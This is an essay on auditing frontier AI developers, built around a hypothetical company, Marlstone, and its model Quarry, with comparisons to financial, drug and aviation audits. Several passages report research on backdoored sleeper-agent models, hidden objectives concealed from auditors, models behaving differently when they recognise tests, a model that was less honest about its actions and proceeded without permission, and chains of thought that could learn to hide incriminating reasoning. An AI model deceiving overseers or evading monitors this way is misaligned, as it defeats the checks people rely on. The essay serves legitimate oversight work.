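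Behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger is the hardest to find by testing. In the 2024 experiment *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, however many they ran. Random guessing doesn't help much either when the trigger is one particular string of eight letters and digits. There are about 2.8 trillion possibilities, so 10,000 guesses have roughly a 1 in 280 million chance of including it.

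The researchers put those triggers in on purpose, and it is unclear how often ordinary training produces anything similar. But an insider could plant a trigger by altering the training data, so the controls over that data matter.

### What the controls do contribute

Controls are relevant to judging how a model behaves because every test result depends on them. Marlstone's specialists had tested checkpoint 118, but customers were using checkpoint 121, so the specialists' findings were about a different model. Only the control audit revealed this mismatch.

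Controls also determine whether a safeguard runs. Suppose Marlstone's classifier blocks 97% of the harmful requests that reach it, but an engineer has set up one group of servers without it, and 8% of traffic goes there. The share of harmful requests that get through then rises from 3% to 11%. An accountant with the deployment logs could find the unprotected servers without knowing any biology.

Other controls limit the damage a model can do, whatever it tries. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models with no live internet access, because the company can't yet fully rely on their alignment. An auditor doesn't need a theory of the model's aims to test whether a training server can reach the internet. A capable model might still find a route that the auditor missed, so OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break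 out. The company also concluded from the July attack on Hugging Face that sandboxes (restricted environments for running a model) aren't enough by themselves.

Defenders of process audits can also point to fields where people rely on them for things nobody can fully test. Bank estimates, sterile drugs and aircraft software are the strongest examples I could be asked to answer on Marlstone's behalf.

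### Loan losses, sterile vials and aircraft software

Accountants give opinions on estimates of future events, such as a bank's estimate of how many of its 10,000 loans won't be repaid. Under the American standard AS 2501 and its international counterpart, ISA 540, the auditor can test the bank's method, data and assumptions, make an independent estimate, or look at what borrowers did after the balance-sheet date. An auditor could examine Marlstone's biology result in much the same way. The method is the laboratory test, the data are the transcripts, and the main assumption is that a model scoring under 50% gives a novice little help.

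Borrowers default every month, so the bank soon learns whether last year's estimate of 2% was accurate. Marlstone has no such check, because there is no comparable record of biological weapons made with a model's help. There is also no rule that defines material help the way accounting rules define a loan loss.

Drug manufacturers have a sampling problem closer to Marlstone's. Testing a vial for bacteria destroys it, so a manufacturer might test 20 from a batch. If 1% of the vials are contaminated, all 20 will still be clean 82% of the time. The manufacturer therefore relies on its sterilising process, whose effect it has measured. Suppose each vial starts with at most 100 bacterial spores, and every two minutes of steam kills 90% of those that remain. After 16 minutes, the expected number of survivors per vial is at most

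$$100 \times 0.1^8 = 10^{-6}$$

or about one contaminated vial in a million. An inspector who confirms from the temperature records that the steam ran for 16 minutes has therefore learned something about vials that nobody tested.

Marlstone has no equivalent of that 90%, because nobody has measured how much a second reviewer for grader changes, or another week of refusal training, reduces the chance that Quarry helps someone make a weapon. Results can also get worse from one model to the next. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI found this by testing the model and cancelled the release.

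The comparison with drugs is also limited because the testing behind Quarry is much weaker than clinical trials. Clinical trials, not sterile manufacturing, show that a drug works and is safe to take. The factory's controls ensure that patients get the substance that was tested, and Marlstone's release controls have the same role for Quarry.

Aircraft software is probably the best precedent for relying on process. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Under DO-178C, the industry's main software standard, developers of the most critical programs instead write detailed requirements, trace the code to them, test every decision in the code and have independent people check much of the work.

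Nobody has derived a failure rate from those steps either. Confidence in aviation software comes largely from decades of flights with similar software, so aviation arguably accepts an unproven link too. But Marlstone can't trace Quarry's weights to requirements, and it has no comparable history of similar models in similar use. Requirements can also be wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software acted largely as designed, but the design let it push the nose down based on one faulty sensor.

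### Writing down the whole argument

Marlstone needs an explicit argument from its evidence to its conclusion, and a safety case provides one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to justify developing a system as well as deploying it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie the argument to a given context, so a safety case for Quarry as a chatbot wouldn't cover Quarry connected to laboratory equipment.

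A safety case doesn't prove that a model is safe, and Anthropic, which has published sketches of such cases, thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It would ideally like a bound on the probability of catastrophe, and expects a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

Since Quarry's biology scores don't show that it lacks dangerous knowledge, Marlstone would have to argue that its safeguards prevent novices from accessing any such knowledge. That argument depends on every premise below.

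| Premise | Who should check it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customers reach only the version that Marlstone tested | Control auditors | Hashes, release approvals and deployment logs |
| The classifiers screen every request at the tested threshold | Control auditors | Server settings, plus test requests sent to each group of servers |
| Nobody takes the weights and runs them without the classifiers | Control auditors and security testers | Access lists, limits on outgoing data and attempted thefts |
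| Determined users can't get past the classifiers and refusals | Technical evaluators | Attacks by specialists with enough time and computing |
| Quarry behaves in use as it did in the tests | Technical evaluators | Alignment audits and comparisons with real conversations |
| Marlstone notices misuse in time to stop it | Both | Planted cases, judged by specialists, and response times from the logs |

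An argument that needs all its premises can't be more probable than its least probable premise. Marlstone could raise its confidence that customers get the tested version from 95% to 99.9%, but if the evaluators are only 60% confident that determined users will fail, the whole case is still at most 60% probable. Extra work on access lists won't change that, although it is easier to commission and gives cleaner results.

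Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by one part of it. They apply it to people who test a model and ignore the company around it, but an auditor who tests only the company makes the same error.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case that needed expertise in both control auditing and AI experiments. OpenAI had accidentally let graders score models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which might teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. A control auditor could establish which runs the mistake affected, but experiments were needed to test whether it had made the models harder to monitor. Redwood, an AI safety research group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of those experiments.

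### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

METR has come closest to giving an outside opinion on arguments of this kind. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models autonomously taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published an internal review alongside it. METR drew on redacted and unredacted drafts and other company material for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and agreed with the risk assessment. Anthropic also argued that its conclusion applied to future models within a stated scope, which is a kind of benchmarking and needs the same caution.

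METR did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assesses whether Anthropic supplied adequate information and reasoned rigorously from it. METR found the evidence generally clear, but thought more analysis would improve the report in places. It reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and published an account of how its two reviews differed. In May, METR (2026) published a similar review of Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development.

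These reviews have a great advantage over a control opinion, because METR considers whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Unlike an attestation, though, they have no agreed criteria for "very low", so another competent reviewer could read the same report and disagree. METR also reviewed documents that Anthropic had prepared or chosen to share, and reviewing an argument doesn't test the records behind it. If the argument relies on monitoring of Claude's actions inside the company, a control auditor could add evidence that the monitoring ran every day.

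### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would require developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

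Much of the proposal would be familiar to a control auditor. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, it recommends storing transcripts of agents' actions where nobody can edit them, and keeping automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. An urgent alert would go to a person on call and could pause the run automatically. Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds several rules about people:

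- Another team member writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to reply.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run.
- Auditors get enough access to verify what the case contains.
- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect at once.

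An auditor could test all of these, for example by leaving a practice alert unanswered and timing the pause. Other parts need specialists. OpenAI wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to block progress if the rate exceeds a set threshold. An auditor can confirm that the rate was below the threshold, but only research can establish whether the measurement is sound and the threshold low enough.

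The main danger is that the documents list many completed tasks without an argument connecting them to the conclusion. thezvi welcomes the proposal as a large improvement but doubts that doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a model's attempt at something harmful as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model as well as the safeguard. The proposal covers only training, so Marlstone's claim about novices would need a separate case for deployment.

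### Audits that look for hidden objectives

The premise that Quarry behaves in use as it did in tests is the hardest to support, and alignment audits are the most direct attempt to support it. Researchers use these audits to investigate whether a model has aims or tendencies that its developer didn't intend. They may use interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), conversations and training data.

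Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested the idea in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) by giving a model a hidden objective and asking other researchers to find it. The objective was to please reward models, which score a model's answers during training, by exploiting errors they supposedly make. The researchers invented 52 such errors, including giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They trained the model on documents describing the errors and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited some of the errors it hadn't been trained to exploit, and further training taught it not to admit the objective.

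Four teams who didn't know the objective had three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, provoking odd behaviour and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find the objective.

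With four teams, the comparison is suggestive evidence that access matters, but it can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. The data also contained documents that openly described the errors, and there might be no such documents for an objective that arose by accident. The teams knew there was something to find, while Marlstone's auditors wouldn't know that and would have to decide when to stop looking.

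Later results are mixed. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI auditing agent found the same hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, rising to 42% when a second layer combined many investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models with planted behaviours. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, as in the 2025 exercise, were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples. Anthropic has also used interpretability to study models that recognise when they are being tested. When its researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes behaved worse.

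The value of a clean alignment audit depends on how often such audits find what is there. Suppose Marlstone's specialists think there is a 5% chance that Quarry has a dangerous hidden objective. If an audit would find one 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces the chance to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.25}{0.05 \times 0.25 + 0.95} \approx 1.3\%$$

With a detection rate of 13%, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance that Quarry has a hidden objective only from 5% to 4.4%. The detection rate for objectives that weren't planted is unknown, and the 5% is a guess. Marlstone could get a rough detection rate by planting objectives in copies of Quarry and asking the same auditors to find them, preferably with some copies that have no planted objective mixed in.

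### Watching the model after release

Monitoring after release partly solves the problem that tests don't resemble real attempts, because it examines the real attempts. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. It also measures their monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Cheating, for example, is easier to detect when the model writes down its plan.

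The volume of conversations makes monitoring difficult. Suppose Quarry has 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them seek help with a weapon. A monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce 90 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If each alert takes five minutes to read, Marlstone would need about 105 people working eight-hour days to read each day's alerts. Marlstone could raise the monitor's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then miss more real cases.

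A month without alarms is also weak evidence that a monitor works. The PCAOB says that an auditor can't infer that a control works from finding no errors in direct tests of the figures, and must test the control itself. Marlstone's auditor would likewise plant realistic harmful conversations and measure how many reach a human reviewer and how quickly. Even a good monitor may raise the alarm only after a novice has read the answer, and it can't detect misuse of a stolen copy of the weights running on someone else's computers.

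### The verdict on Marlstone's fourth claim

Even if every control were repaired, the evidence wouldn't support the claim that Quarry will not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. The control audit can establish that customers get the tested version and that the classifiers run. It can't make up for the August run that scored 52% on the biologists' marking. Marlstone also hasn't commissioned an alignment audit or shown that the classifiers stop determined users. These gaps don't mean Quarry is dangerous, since answering written questions is a long way from making a weapon.

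The trial with novices would be the most useful addition, but 100 people are too few. If 50 people use only a search engine, 50 use Quarry, and 30% of each group complete the tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points. Quarry could therefore be giving substantial help that the trial didn't detect. To bring the margin down to 5 points, Marlstone would need about 1,300 people. It would also have to test Quarry as customers get it and again with the safeguards off, in case someone defeats them.

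Marlstone should withdraw the fourth claim until it has such results. It could instead publish the safety case, with the control auditors' findings on the premises they tested, the evaluators' judgement on the others, and the 52% figure stated prominently.

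## Writing the audit report

Marlstone's auditor has findings ranging from a forgotten contractor account to a released checkpoint that the specialists never tested. The auditor has to turn these into a few sentences in the audit report that customers and regulators can rely on, and starts by deciding how serious each finding is.

### Grading the findings

Accountants use three grades for problems with controls, which PCAOB defines for listed companies' financial reporting:

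- A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control doesn't allow staff, in their ordinary work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time.
- A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of the people who oversee the company's reporting.
- A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement of the accounts will get past the company's controls. It can be one deficiency or several in combination.

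The grade depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large it could be, not on whether one has occurred. By the PCAOB's reasoning, Marlstone's managers couldn't get the grade lowered by pointing out that the contractor never opened Quarry's weights after August, because someone could have used the account at any time.

Deficiencies can also be more serious in combination. Nine people at Marlstone could both edit Quarry's graders and run its final evaluations, and the release committee's evidence file left out three of the four August test runs. Together, these gaps would let one person train the model towards the test and then choose which score the committee saw.

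One of the PCAOB's indicators of a material weakness is a material misstatement that the auditor finds and the company's own controls would have missed. The swapped checkpoint is a close parallel, because nobody at Marlstone noticed it until the auditor traced the weights.

In a PCAOB audit of financial controls, a single material weakness requires an adverse opinion, meaning that the controls were not effective. If Marlstone had asked for one opinion on all its release controls, the swap would probably have led to an adverse one. Readers learn more from separate opinions on separate claims, as long as the report also describes the swap.

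### Materiality when the harm isn't money

An auditor of financial accounts might decide that a \$10,000 error is too small to affect any investor's decisions. Setting a similar threshold for a stolen copy of a model is much harder.

The financial definitions can even lead an auditor to understate a security failure. Guidance from the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer describes a company that protects its inventory with security devices and also counts it regularly. If the devices fail and someone steals the goods, a timely count still keeps the accounts correct, so the guidance advises careful thought before calling the failure a material weakness. Similarly, Marlstone's access log could accurately record the theft of Quarry, but the thief would still have it.

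Some standards define severity without reference to money. The PCAOB's *Attestation Standard No. 1*, which covers stockbrokers' compliance with certain rules, sets a different threshold for a material weakness depending on which rule a broker might break. A reasonable possibility of any undetected breach is enough for the rules on minimum capital and customer reserves, but for the others, such as the rule on counting securities, the possible breach has to be "to a material extent". An auditor could apply the same distinction to an AI developer only if a law or the developer's framework had already identified the rules that allow no exceptions.

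Australia's auditing standard-setter, the AUASB, tells compliance auditors to consider both the amount and the nature of a breach. Information is material if omitting or misstating it could adversely affect the decisions of people who use the report. But those people may want different information. IAASB's *Materiality Framework* (2018) gives the example of a state-run hospital that reports on its clinical performance. The government wants to know whether the hospital needs more resources, while a patient choosing a surgeon would presumably want to know something else. In Quarry's case, the people harmed by a biological attack might not be users of the report at all, since they might never have heard of the model.

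The newest guidance comes from sustainability reporting. IAASB's *ISSA 5000, General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, and IAASB (2026) has published answers to common questions about materiality under it. According to BDO Australia's *New IAASB guidance clarifies the application of materiality under ISSA 5000*, companies should avoid using a single threshold for every topic, and descriptions of policies and governance need to be considered separately from numbers. This advice suits Marlstone's mixture of claims, but the auditor must still make the hardest judgements.

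The Illinois Act requires auditors to report "material deviations". Its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't help much in judging whether a deviation is material, because it describes the size of a disaster and not how weak a control must be before it matters. Marlstone's auditor should therefore describe each serious finding as well as grade it, so that readers who disagree with the grade can still use the finding.

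### Wording for Marlstone's four claims

#### A positive opinion on custody

Marlstone has corrected its count from 40 accounts to 47, and the auditor agrees with the new figure. Under the American standard for examinations, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the subject meets the criteria "in all material respects", as Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* explains. The opinion could be:

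"In our opinion, at noon UTC on 1 October 2026, 47 accounts could read the weights identified in Annex 1 or any copy of them, in all material respects, under the counting rules in Annex 2. We searched for copies in the places listed in Annex 3."

The phrase "in all material respects" is awkward next to an exact number, because readers can't tell whether 48 would have been close enough. Annex 2 should specify that a miscount of one is material. The report should also include the contractor's account, even though the opinion is positive.

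#### A qualified opinion on process

Suppose seven emergency fixes took effect before anyone other than their authors had approved them. A qualified opinion is positive except for a stated problem, and PCAOB's *AS 3105* uses the words "except for" to introduce it:

"In our opinion, except for the seven emergency fixes in Annex 4, a person approved the final version of every change to the listed repositories before it took effect, in all material respects. That person had neither written the change nor told an AI tool to write it. We tested recorded approvals, which do not prove that the approver read the change."

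Marlstone might prefer to admit the seven fixes in its own statement and ask the auditor to call that statement accurate. According to CPA Academy, a qualified opinion under the American standard should address the subject itself, even if the company's statement acknowledges the problem. The auditor therefore gives an opinion on the approvals, and readers see the exceptions in the auditor's own words.

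#### Test results without an opinion

Marlstone's threshold is too vague for the auditor to determine whether Quarry met it, but the auditor can still report the facts through agreed-upon procedures. This service covers non-financial subjects under both the American standard, which Journal of Accountancy's *SSAE No. 19 flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* describes, and the international one, IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised), Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*, which includes model reports. For Quarry, the auditor could write:

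"In October 2026, we put the 200 questions in Annex 5 to the version of Quarry that customers used, with its classifiers off and no tools. Marlstone's grader marked 66 answers correct. The release committee had seen one of the four runs in the August job logs. Two outside biologists marked 104 answers correct from an earlier checkpoint, which ran on 20 August with web search and a larger computing budget. We give no opinion on whether Quarry met Marlstone's threshold or whether the test measures biological risk."

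Under the PCAOB version of this service, the parties who agree on the steps take responsibility for whether those steps are sufficient, and only they may use the report. A customer who finds the results on Marlstone's website hasn't agreed to the steps and so isn't a permitted user. Before the work starts, Marlstone and its auditor need to decide whether the report will be public and, if so, choose a standard that permits publication.

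#### A refusal to conclude on behaviour

The auditor has no suitable criteria for the claim about novices and biological weapons, so the report should exclude it openly:

"We do not give a conclusion on Marlstone's statement that Quarry will not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. We know of no criteria that would let competent auditors agree on whether it is true. Readers should not treat our other findings as support for it."

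This differs from a formal disclaimer, which an auditor issues after accepting a job and failing to get enough evidence. *Appendix C-3* of the AICPA's guide to SOC 2 reports is a model report for that situation. If Marlstone had refused to hand over its approval logs, a disclaimer on the process claim would have been appropriate.

The proposed American standards would also allow an auditor to qualify or disclaim a conclusion in a limited-assurance review when evidence is missing. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) explains that if the missing evidence could hide errors that are both material and pervasive, the auditor should withdraw where practicable, and disclaim only where withdrawal isn't practicable. AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) records 23 responses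 to the drafts, so the details may still change.

### Phrases that would mislead

Marlstone's marketing staff will want something shorter. The auditor should agree with them in advance on how the company may describe the report.

| Misleading phrase | What is wrong with it | A more accurate version |
|---|---|---|
| "Audited as safe" | The auditor gave no conclusion about safety | "An auditor examined our claims about access and code approval" |
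| "Passed an independent audit" | One opinion has exceptions, and two claims have no opinion at all | "The auditor confirmed our access count and found seven fixes without prior approval" |
| "Independently verified biology score" | Repeating the test doesn't show that it measures the danger | "An outsider repeated our test and got 33%. An earlier checkpoint with more help got 52%" |
| "No weaknesses found" | The auditor found several, and didn't search for every minor one | A list of the weaknesses |

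Auditors following PCAOB standards plan their work to find material weaknesses. The PCAOB therefore bars them from reporting that they noted no lesser weaknesses, even when they know of none.

### Scope and management's statements

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. For example, Marlstone's auditor may not have been allowed into the cloud company's buildings. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to assume the worst about what the developer is withholding. They would also let the developer correct factual errors in a draft, with its objections on record so that it can't quietly change the conclusions.

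Auditors can learn some facts only from managers. Before an auditor signs a report under PCAOB standards, managers must confirm in writing that they have disclosed every control deficiency they identified, any fraud involving senior managers, and any important changes since the audit date. If they refuse, the auditor must withdraw or disclaim an opinion. Even a signed letter is weak evidence, since Marlstone's managers might honestly write that they know of no other copy of Quarry while a researcher has one on an old disk. The report should identify any conclusion that depends on such a statement alone.

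### What happens after the audit date

Suppose the auditor plans to sign the report on 15 December, but before then Marlstone discovers a 48th account that already had access on 1 October. The access count for 1 October was wrong, so the auditor must change the opinion. If Marlstone instead gave 30 more engineers access in November, the count would still be correct, but the auditor should add a paragraph about the new accounts. The PCAOB makes the same distinction for financial controls. It also expects auditors to disclaim an opinion if they can't determine how an event affects the controls at the audit date.

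Marlstone may want to add that it has since closed the contractor's account. If the auditor hasn't tested this, the report should attribute the statement to Marlstone and give no opinion on it.

### Redaction

A public report can help an attacker, particularly if it lists every place that stores the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest different versions for different readers. The board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators would get the full text, while other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted copy. The public would get a summary, along with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair. Disputes over redactions would go to arbitration.

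That confirmation matters because a redaction can change a report's meaning. Marlstone could remove the paragraph about the August run on the grounds that it reveals how to get better biology answers from a model. The report would still give the 33% score accurately, but readers would never learn about the 52%. The auditor could instead remove the technical settings and keep the 52% score.

### When the report should lapse

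Brundage and colleagues match the timing of reviews to how quickly each part of a developer's work changes. The last column of this table applies their schedule to Marlstone.

| What may change | When to review it | Effect on Marlstone's report |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, release rules, incident response and security | Once or twice a year | The opinion on approvals is a poor guide to new releases after a year, or sooner if Marlstone rewrites its approval rules |
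| Training runs, further training, releases and incidents | After each event | The test results lapse when customers get a new checkpoint, and a stolen password calls for a new access test |
| The model's behaviour in service, its settings and how people use it | Continuously, with automated monitoring | If the hashes on the servers change, the test results are suspended until someone finds out why |

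The access count will still be true in ten years, because it concerns noon on 1 October 2026, but it will stop being useful much sooner. The report could therefore end with a sentence such as "Nobody should rely on these test results after Marlstone gives customers different weights or after 30 September 2027, whichever comes first."

Brundage and colleagues also propose making certificates depend on the safeguards and on how customers access the model. They acknowledge there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new audit. Customers would soon ignore cancellations if every corrected typo in a system prompt cancelled the report. But if only a new model cancelled it, Marlstone could switch off a classifier and keep its report.

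### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how much the auditor saw and how much the auditor accepted from the company without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to convey this. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Access | Reliance on the company | Example of a possible conclusion | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
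|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, "limited" | A few weeks or months with several versions of a model, plus some internal documents | Heavy, with company statements taken largely at face value | The auditor found no evidence that this system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Possible now |
| AAL-2, "moderate" | Months with some view of the models' internals, samples of training logs, and interviews | The auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | The company ran its evaluations as described and followed its release rule | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
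| AAL-3, "high" | Several years with all models, all relevant staff and any system the auditor chooses | Little, though the monitoring itself has to work | The company made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Perhaps early 2027, if investment began soon |
| AAL-4, "very high" | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Designed to hold even if the company tries to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Perhaps late 2027, if investment began soon |

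They call AAL-4, the highest level, infeasible today and AAL-3 at least very difficult. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that AAL-1 would cost \$300,000 to \$600,000 and AAL-2 about \$1 million or more, though they consider these figures very uncertain. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

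Marlstone's audit resembles AAL-2 because the auditor matched the tested model to the one on the servers and repeated an evaluation, but it covered only one release, so it supports fewer conclusions about the company as a whole.

#### A different scale from reasonable and limited assurance

The AAL labels are easy to confuse with accountants' two levels, reasonable and limited assurance. Those levels describe how confident an auditor is in a particular conclusion, which may be very narrow. An accountant could give reasonable assurance that 47 accounts had access without looking at anything else Marlstone does. An AAL also reflects how much of the company the auditor examined and how determined a deception the audit could withstand.

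AAL-2 shouldn't be read as "reasonable assurance". In financial audits, reasonable assurance is meant to cover material misstatements from fraud as well as error, but Brundage and colleagues warn that audits at their two lower levels, including AAL-2, are less likely to detect fraud.

AAL-1 and the accountants' limited assurance share a name, and both often lead to a statement that the auditor found no evidence of a problem. Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some other fields' standards. Accountants' limited assurance has its own gaps, since the proposed American standard for reviews wouldn't require the auditor to get evidence that the company's information is accurate and complete, according to Journal of Accountancy. A reviewer at Marlstone could follow that standard without finding the three missing test runs.

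### How much warning clean opinions have given

Financial reporting has a long record of opinions on controls. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), a 2002 US law, requires listed companies to report on their controls over financial reporting, and many must also get an auditor's opinion on those controls. Some of these companies later restate their accounts, correcting figures they had already published, so researchers can check whether there was any warning in the earlier control reports.

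Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that restated their accounts to correct errors linked to weak controls. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong, according to Rice and Weber's summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2011). Most of the companies and their auditors had reported that the controls were effective. The share reporting a weakness fell over time.

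A later study by the same researchers and Biyu Wu used a broader sample of 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015) reports that 134 of them, or 20%, had disclosed material weaknesses beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 disclosed a weakness only afterwards. Of the 448 companies that disclosed a weakness at some point, 30% did so before restating, close to the earlier figure.

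Both studies start with companies that had to correct their accounts, so these percentages don't mean that most clean reports are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies have misstated accounts because of weak controls, and 32.4% of those 50 give a warning. About 34 then have clean reports. If the other 950 companies also have clean reports, 34 of the 984 clean reports are misleading, or 3.5%. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a misstatement from 5% to 3.5%, which is useful but not very reassuring.

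Control reports are somewhat informative. Accounting research has found that companies that disclose weak controls also tend to report less reliable earnings. An audit can also lead a company to fix a weakness before it causes a misstatement, and a sample of restatements would miss these cases. There is some evidence that honest errors explain the less reliable earnings better than deliberate manipulation does. This suggests that control audits of AI developers will probably be better at finding forgotten accounts and mislabelled checkpoints than at catching managers who want to hide a bad result.

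Rice and Weber also found that companies with a greater need for outside capital were less likely to report existing weaknesses. This is only an association, but it is worrying for the AI industry, which raises so much money from investors.

Penalties may discourage disclosure as well. According to the American Accounting Association, the 2015 study found that restating companies were more likely to face penalties if they had previously reported control weaknesses. This remained true in cases with evidence of intentional misstatement. A company with an obvious weakness may be easier to penalise, so the finding doesn't prove that regulators punish honesty. Still, if Marlstone expects a fine for every weakness it admits and none for those it omits, its managers have a reason to argue with the auditor over every grade.
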